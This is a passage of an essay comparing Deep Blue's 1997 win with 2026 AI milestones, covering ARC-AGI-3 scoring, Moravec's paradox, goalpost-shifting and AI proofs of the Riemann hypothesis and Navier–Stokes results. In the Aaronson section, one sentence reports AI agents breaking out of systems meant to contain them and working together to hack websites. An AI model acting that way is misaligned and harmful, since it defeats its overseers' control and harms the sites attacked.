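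People who do well on one intelligence test tend to do well on others, so a few tests can indicate a person's general ability. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to combine superhuman abilities in some areas with subhuman ones in others. If they are right, evaluators can't assume that a machine with one ability also has the others that usually accompany it in people. They have to test each ability and report the failures too.

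Help can raise a model's score substantially. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports the model's best score under two setups. The model scored 62.7% with the standard setup, in which it keeps only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own setup, which also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

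OpenAI had already argued for such a setup for an earlier model in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The Decoder reports that Chollet accepts general settings that are open to all users, provided the developer reports them and their cost, but rules out software "custom-made to solve the benchmark". That distinction seems fair, since a person playing the games can also remember their earlier thinking. The 62.7% figure is still useful because it shows how much of the performance depends on that memory.

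An AI system can also receive help before the test. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* notes that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to the test data while developing its model o3. That access may partly explain why o3 solved more than a quarter of the problems.

ARC Prize stated beforehand what beating its test would mean. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines it as needing no more actions than people do, on average, in games the system has never seen. ARC Prize also said at the launch that a near-perfect score wouldn't be "proof of achieving AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that it repeated this after Astra's result, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed people to "the AGI era". ARC Prize's caution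 therefore wasn't an excuse invented in September. It also admitted that it had wrongly expected machines to go on needing more actions than people, when Astra needed fewer on 96% of the levels.

A test's name doesn't establish what skill a machine used to pass it. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) gives the example of a "reading comprehension" test on which machines outscored people, leading to headlines about computers reading better than humans. Machines can succeed on many such tests by picking up statistical patterns in the questions, without having the skill in the name.

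### Tasks that are hard for people

People often judge how hard a task will be for a narrow program by how hard it is for them. Hans Moravec warned against this in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He observed that it was fairly easy to make computers do well at checkers or intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and movement. His explanation was that evolution has been improving perception and movement for a billion years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and seems hard because people aren't yet good at it.

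The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology) that nobody has ever tested the claim on a fair sample of tasks. Playing tic-tac-toe is easy for both people and machines, and picking hit songs is hard for both, but AI researchers leave such tasks out because they find them uninteresting. Among the tasks that remain, those that are easy for people seem hard for machines, and the reverse. Computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until it improved dramatically in about 2012.

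Narayanan is right that Moravec's paradox is a poor forecasting rule, but Moravec's examples are enough to support the weaker point that a task's difficulty for people doesn't show that it needs general ability. Narayanan suggests a better clue: whether the task has fixed rules and a quick, reliable way to check answers. Chess has both, so a program can play millions of games and learn who won each one. There is no way to give a program immediate, accurate verdicts on millions of legal arguments.

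### First steps

Some people who accept that a milestone is narrow still call it a first step towards general intelligence. Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, lists this as the first of four common fallacies about AI. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early machine translation researcher, named it the "first-step fallacy", and Hubert Dreyfus adopted the term. In *A History of First Step Fallacies*, Dreyfus (2012) describes it as the belief that all work on computer intelligence, however trivial, moves along a continuum that ends in AI. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to a monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon.

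Mitchell's examples are Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. GPT-3 now looks like a poor example of a fallacy, because later language models use much the same basic method and can do a much wider range of tasks. Dreyfus's argument shows that a narrow success may not lead to general ability, but it doesn't show that a particular success won't.

One way to judge whether a milestone is evidence of general ability is to see what improves when developers scale up the same method. More speed made programs like Deep Blue better only at chess, as anyone could have predicted in 1997 by asking what a version ten times as fast would be able to do. Language models improved at translation, programming and many other tasks at once when developers gave them more training and computing power.

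### Shifting standards

Defenders of AI have long complained that critics dismiss its achievements. Chollet quotes the AI historian Pamela McCorduck, who wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, critics replied, "that's not thinking". Deni Ellis Béchard makes the same complaint in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, citing a friend's view that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike, or even superhuman. Semafor's *AI keeps pushing intelligence boundaries* (2025) highlights Béchard's example of GPT-4.5, which passed the Turing test that year with little news coverage.

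Chollet answers that the complaint about moving goalposts confuses the process of intelligence with its product. When engineers write a chess program, the intelligence is in the engineers. The odds calculation supports a similar answer, because someone who learns that a narrow machine has a 90% chance of passing, rather than 1%, should change their mind about what a pass means. *Summits and Goalposts* calls such achievements "false summits" and the complaint "too quick".

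These replies work well for Deep Blue, because people could point out that its methods were specific to chess, but less well for a general model that passes a test nobody built it for. A critic may suspect that the model learned a shortcut from its training data, but would need to check this, for example by changing the questions so that the shortcut no longer works.

A critic who is honestly revising should therefore be able to name the narrow route to the milestone and give some evidence that the machine took it. McDermott could do this in 1997. Hofstadter could too for chess, but he then moved the test to music and literature without explaining why those had no narrow route. A critic who proposes a new standard should explain why it has none and say what result would change their mind.

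The revision also has to apply to failures. In the table, whenever a pass leaves the probability at 10%, a failure leaves it there too. The two effects can differ in size. In the second row, a failure divides the odds by 7, while a pass only triples them. But nobody can consistently count a machine's failures as evidence against general ability and its successes as no evidence. Dreyfus came close to doing this when he cited weak chess programs as evidence against AI in 1965 and dismissed a strong one in 1997.

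Repeated revisions should count against a critic's judgment, even if each one is reasonable. Suppose a critic gives narrow machines a 1% chance of passing each of four unrelated tests, and a narrow machine passes every one. If the estimates were right, the chance of that would be about 1 in 100 million, so the critic is evidently bad at seeing how narrow machines could pass. The critic should start with a much higher estimate than 1% for the fifth test. A pass would then be weaker evidence of general ability, but the critic would also have less reason to predict that no machine will pass.

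## The chess comparison in arguments about Go and mathematics

In 2026 people cited Deep Blue in arguments about AI and mathematics and drew opposite conclusions from it. There had already been a smaller version of the same argument about Go.

### Go after Deep Blue

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. In July 1997, less than three months after Kasparov's defeat, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years or even longer for a computer to beat people at Go. The reporter, George Johnson, wrote that such a win would be a sign that artificial intelligence was becoming as good as the real thing.

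The estimate had a reasonable basis. A Go position has about 250 legal moves, so each extra ply multiplies the work by about 16 even with perfect pruning, compared with 6 in chess. A computer fast enough to search 12 ply in chess would search fewer than 8 in Go. Go stones also all have the same value, so programmers couldn't start from piece values as Shannon had.

AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016. If Hut's estimate counts as a forecast of 2097, it was 81 years too late. The wait was 19 years instead of 100, so Hut overestimated it by a factor of about five, whereas Simon and Newell underestimated the wait for chess by a factor of four. AlphaGo overcame the search problem by using neural networks to guide its search, as AlphaZero later did.

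Johnson's inference about Go failed as Hofstadter's had about chess, because AlphaGo could only play Go. But AlphaZero showed that the method behind AlphaGo could be applied more widely.

### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

In July 2025 Google's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. It scored 35 points within the time limit, enough to earn a human contestant a gold medal. OpenAI announced the same score for one of its models. A year earlier, DeepMind's systems had scored 28, but people had to translate the problems into a computer language first, and the systems ran for days.

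Kit Yates, a mathematician at the University of Bath, discussed these scores in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*. He put AI in mathematics roughly where chess programs had been a few decades earlier. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told him that the equivalent of Kasparov's defeat would come when a computer proved a theorem that no human could prove. Buzzard thought AI had not yet produced anything interesting that mathematicians didn't already know.

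That changed within a year. Romero (2026), who writes about AI, describes OpenAI and Anthropic models settling a series of old conjectures between May and August. The table lists two of those results and the two that drew most of the comparisons with chess.

| 2026 | Result | AI system | Human contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Disproof of Erdős's 1946 conjecture about equal distances between points | Unreleased OpenAI model | None in finding the proof |
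| July | Disproof of the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture | Anthropic's Fable | None in finding the counterexample |
| September | Breakdown of the Navier–Stokes equations | OpenAI model | The general approach |
| November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Anthropic's Claude | Months of guidance |

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the equations can produce a physically impossible result from a smooth flow, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the answer. OpenAI's model showed that they can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, puts the computing cost at $15 million or more.

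Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, wrote, "This is a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment," in a statement quoted in Howlett's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*. He wanted mathematicians to take time to discuss where their field should go next. Buckmaster was also a rival of OpenAI. He and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on the same problem with Anthropic's models, using an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI started its successful attempt after hearing about their progress, which OpenAI denied.

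His comparison may be more exact than he intended. Deep Blue's win was a famous early success, but machines were not clearly stronger than the best players until eight or nine years later. In mathematics, the next big result came ten weeks later.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are spread out. Near a large number x, about 1 in every ln x whole numbers is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up 1/ln x for every whole number from 2 to a million gives an estimate of about 78,627 primes. The true count is 78,498, so the estimate is off by 129. The hypothesis implies that as the upper limit rises, this error never grows much faster than the limit's square root, which is 1,000 for a limit of a million.

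On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). By the next day the organisations behind Lean had confirmed the proof, and several separate checking programs had accepted it (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). Alpöge's attempt at a version for people to read passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

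Few people had expected the proof so soon. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Terence Tao of UCLA, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, which was 24 years too late. Skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that another of the million-dollar problems would be solved by the end of the year. A single surprise doesn't refute a 10% forecast, but the experts here erred on the late side, while the best-known chess forecast predicted a date 30 years too early.

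Buzzard's rule leaves the date of the Deep Blue moment in mathematics open to dispute. The Navier–Stokes proof used a human approach, and two people were close behind. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a 900-page draft of a rival proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI, which mathematicians are still working through. If it holds up, the hypothesis wasn't a theorem that no human could prove. The Jacobian result may fit best, though it was a disproof. These candidates all fall within six months of each other, whereas the choice of rule moved the date for chess by at least nine years.

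### Marcus: a special-purpose success

Two days after the Riemann proof was announced, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, compared it with Deep Blue in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026). He called Deep Blue's win an amazing use of brute force that "didn't generalize to all that much else", and he expects much the same of the proof.

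He gives two main reasons. Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, steered the work for months, so Claude didn't do it alone. The work also relied on Lean, which checks proofs by computer, and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had written in Lean over several years. Biology, business and robotics have no comparable library and no comparable way to check work by computer.

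The point about guidance is fair for Riemann, but McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Alpöge as saying that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Like Marcus, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes people in November as generally still choosing the problems and supplying the first strategies.

But the objection doesn't cover everything AI did in mathematics that year. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a publicly available model, proved the 50-year-old Cycle Double Cover conjecture. It finished in one hour. Its instructions were to spend at least eight hours before giving up.

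In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell cites Clever Hans as a warning. Hans was a horse in the early 1900s who seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to small movements that his questioners made without knowing it. If a mathematician guides a model for months, it can be hard to tell how much of the answer came from the mathematician. Telling a model to keep trying gives it no mathematical hint, so results like the July one are better evidence of what models can do unaided.

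### Aaronson: explaining away each success

Aaronson argued the opposite in September, two months before the Riemann proof. He complained of a "shell game" in which people say that of course AI can do whatever it has just done, then name something it can't do yet as the real test. Once AI does that too, they choose a new test.

He dates the first signs to AlphaGo rather than Deep Blue, but defenders of AI had long made the same complaint about chess.

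Aaronson argues that if he would have agreed in 2006 that the news of recent weeks looked like the start of the Singularity, the point at which AI progress runs far beyond what people can follow, then honesty requires him to say so now. He thinks he would have agreed, so he concludes that the Singularity has started.

Chess shows a weakness in this test. If Hofstadter had heard in 1979 about Deep Blue's later win, he should have concluded, based on what he had just written, that the machine was generally intelligent. That conclusion would have been wrong because his beliefs about what chess requires were wrong. People sometimes revise a standard because they have learned that it was a bad one.

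Aaronson's case is stronger than that example because he doesn't rely on one task. His post cites news of AI agents breaking out of the systems meant to contain them and working together to hack websites, as well as solving a famous mathematical problem. A sceptic has to explain each of these, and explanations invented separately after the fact deserve less trust.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about the dangers of advanced AI, called the Riemann hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as the warning sign, so in this case the standard hadn't moved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that one could previously ask whether AI was solving only those famous problems that happened to suit it.

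Naming a test in advance prevents one kind of excuse but doesn't make the test a good one, since people named chess in advance too. In March 2026 Tao said that mathematicians valued the Riemann hypothesis partly because they were fairly sure that proving it would take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. That belief was based on people's failed attempts to prove it, much as beliefs about chess were based on how people played. Nobody yet knows whether the 17 million lines contain such an idea.

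### Romero, Yates and Patel: chess as a poor guide

Yates argued in 2025 that mathematics differs from chess and Go because the games are very large but finite, while mathematics can supply new problems without limit. Romero wrote in the summer of 2026 that AI wouldn't "solve" mathematics as it had chess and Go, because mathematics isn't one-dimensional. He quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI, who said in August that the company's model wasn't building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting new conjectures.

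The finiteness of chess is less important than Yates suggests. Deep Blue examined a negligible part of the game and would have gained nothing from knowing that the rest was finite. Its programmers benefited from the fixed rules and clear result of chess. Proving a stated theorem in Lean also has these features, so it resembles chess quite closely. The comparison does not extend to choosing which theorem is worth proving, because that task has neither fixed rules nor a clear result.

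Another objection is that Deep Blue played only chess, while the models that prove theorems also write programs, translate and hold conversations. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel only partly agrees. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he calls OpenAI's GPT-6 "also narrow" because it can solve million-dollar problems but can't edit his videos. He adds that it does basically everything far better than GPT-3 did.

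These two objections support different conclusions about comparing an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the defeat of the chess champion. If mathematics is open-ended, the comparison makes the achievement look too complete, because AI still has a lot of mathematics left to do. The comparison also makes the models look too narrow if they have many abilities.

In November Yates changed comparisons and suggested that the Riemann proof might be the "Move 37" of mathematics, after a move in AlphaGo's second game against Lee that surprised professionals and turned out to be excellent. Marcus and Yates were therefore comparing the same proof to two different game-playing programs, one to stress brute force and the other to mark the moment when AI overtook people. AlphaGo's move became famous for its originality, and it's too early to call the Riemann proof original.

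### Deep Blue and the 2026 systems side by side

Three of the questions for judging a milestone separate the two cases fairly well.

| Question | Deep Blue in 1997 | The models behind the 2026 results |
|---|---|---|
| What is the cheapest narrow route? | Fast search with a chess evaluation function | Possibly a search for proofs that a computer can check, but no maths-only program has proved Riemann |
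| Did people build it for the task? | Yes, including 480 chips that could only play chess | Partly: general models with a lot of training in mathematics |
| Does the same system do unlike tasks? | No | Yes, but unevenly |

Marcus would answer the question about the route by pointing to Lean, mathlib and a gifted guide. Lean does matter. Aaronson wrote in November that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed to be retracted, while several without one had been wrong. But Lean checks proofs that a model still has to find, whereas Deep Blue's chips did the searching, examining more than 99.9% of the positions.

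"Brute force" is also a doubtful description of how the models find their results. Romero reports that Tao studied the Jacobian counterexample and thought it highly unlikely that Fable had found it by brute force. Treating the 2026 results like Deep Blue's win requires showing that a program with no broad ability could have produced them. Nobody has shown this, though in 1979 nobody had yet seen a narrow program beat the chess champion either.

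AI companies have deliberately trained models in mathematics, though nobody could have trained them on the answer to an open problem. Romero points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have paid mathematicians for two years to write out how they think so that models can learn from it. Companies can also reward a model automatically for a correct proof. The essay *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (August 2026) therefore goes too far when it argues that nobody explicitly designed or planned the models' mathematical abilities and that these emerged as the models became more capable.

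Outsiders can't easily tell how specialised the training was. When OpenAI released hundreds of results in October, Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that the company had disclosed neither its procedure nor its failure rate. He wrote that the system could be a real step towards general intelligence or could have no generality at all. His November comparison with Deep Blue, which was clearly specialised, was less careful.

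The clearest difference is breadth. Deep Blue couldn't play checkers. This is the strongest part of Aaronson's argument and the hardest fact for Marcus to fit into his comparison. Marcus can reply that even when a system has many abilities, progress in one doesn't necessarily spread to the others. Williams raises the same possibility, a world in which AI solves the hardest mathematical problems but struggles to plan a wedding. Patel's video editor is an example of this uneven ability.

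Marcus and Yudkowsky disagree less than they seem to, because both expect the methods to work best where answers can be checked. Yudkowsky expects the methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test. Marcus thinks formal checking works well in mathematics and is difficult elsewhere. They disagree about how many fields have answers that can be checked, and Yudkowsky's main worry is that AI research is one of them.

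Whichever side is right, the chess comparison holds in one respect, since a machine's success can leave researchers with little new understanding. McCarthy complained in 1997 that a champion machine had taught researchers very little about intelligence. After the Riemann proof, Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Mathematicians have a better chance of learning from the proof, because all of it is public, while IBM retired Deep Blue after six games against the champion. Aaronson expects that understanding the proof will take them years.

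### Kasparov in 2026

Kasparov gave his own view of what his defeat means now in an interview with the Washington Post. Friedel published excerpts in August in *Kasparov on machine intelligence* (2026), but Skai.gr had already carried a Greek translation of the interview on 1 July, *Ο Γκάρι Κασπάροφ για όσα δεν καταλαβαίνουν οι οραματιστές της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης* (2026).

In his 2017 book *Deep Thinking*, Kasparov had argued that human and machine intelligence differ in kind. He told the interviewer that the previous six months had made him feel more and more that he was right. Early AI researchers expected machines to reproduce human thought, he said, but progress came mainly from an enormous increase in computing power. He also cited Moravec's paradox.

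At the time of the interview, the May result was at most a few weeks old and the other three in the table hadn't happened. These results wouldn't necessarily have changed Kasparov's mind, because a machine can differ from people in kind and still outperform them, as Deep Blue did. In 1989 he wrongly concluded from that difference that no machine would ever beat him. He still thinks of AI as an exceptional tool rather than a superintelligence that will replace people, but a difference in kind doesn't establish that limit either.

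Kasparov is more impressed by what AI can do than this may suggest. In September, Kasparov (2026) wrote in *A Machine Beat Me at Chess. I'm Still Rooting for AI* that AI could now do far more than "embarrass a Russian chess player", and gave examples from medicine and self-driving cars. He used his defeat to argue for optimism and thought that people exaggerated the risk of AI ending the world. He joked that he was the first knowledge worker of the AI era to lose his job to a machine, though he remained world champion until 2000.

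Francisco Toro had drawn a similar hopeful lesson in Persuasion in 2023. Top players now train with chess programs and play better than any earlier generation, and Toro expected the same of lawyers, doctors and engineers. But tournament rules ban computers during play, and spectators want to watch people. A patient who wants the right diagnosis has no such reason to prefer a human. Mathematicians are in between, since they want to understand theorems as well as know which ones are true.

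### Patel: a narrow machine that builds other machines

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) bases his forecast on mathematics rather than chess. He describes how models went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours in 2026, and he expects AI research to follow the same path. He thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and will be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

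The philosopher Toby Ord objected that there was very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this but replies that AI solved a million-dollar problem without either ability. He adds that lacking them matters less in AI research. Mathematicians prove theorems largely to gain understanding, whereas AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes a model better, and they can measure that without a theory of why it does.

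Patel claims that even a narrow AI that does AI research would build more general machines, because that is what AI researchers make. He doesn't claim that such an AI must have general ability itself, so his argument avoids the mistake that Hofstadter and Kasparov made about chess. Deep Blue produced only chess moves, so it could not have built more general machines.

The argument depends on whether researchers have good measures of general progress. Cindy Wu objected on X that most of the work is defining a measure a system can't cheat on. Patel answers that researchers already have several, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how quickly it masters a new video game.

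Computer chess is a reason for caution here, because it shows that a measure can improve steadily while tracking only one skill. Programmers had an excellent measure in ratings, which rose for decades, but the programs got no better at anything other than chess.

Patel's best reply comes from the history of language models. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind those models, to improve translation, but it also worked for generating other text and images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems, and those models became useful in many other fields. Both methods spread well beyond their original tasks, as AlphaGo's did on a smaller scale and Deep Blue's did not. But people had to apply the methods to each new field, and Patel's forecast requires AI to do much of that work itself.
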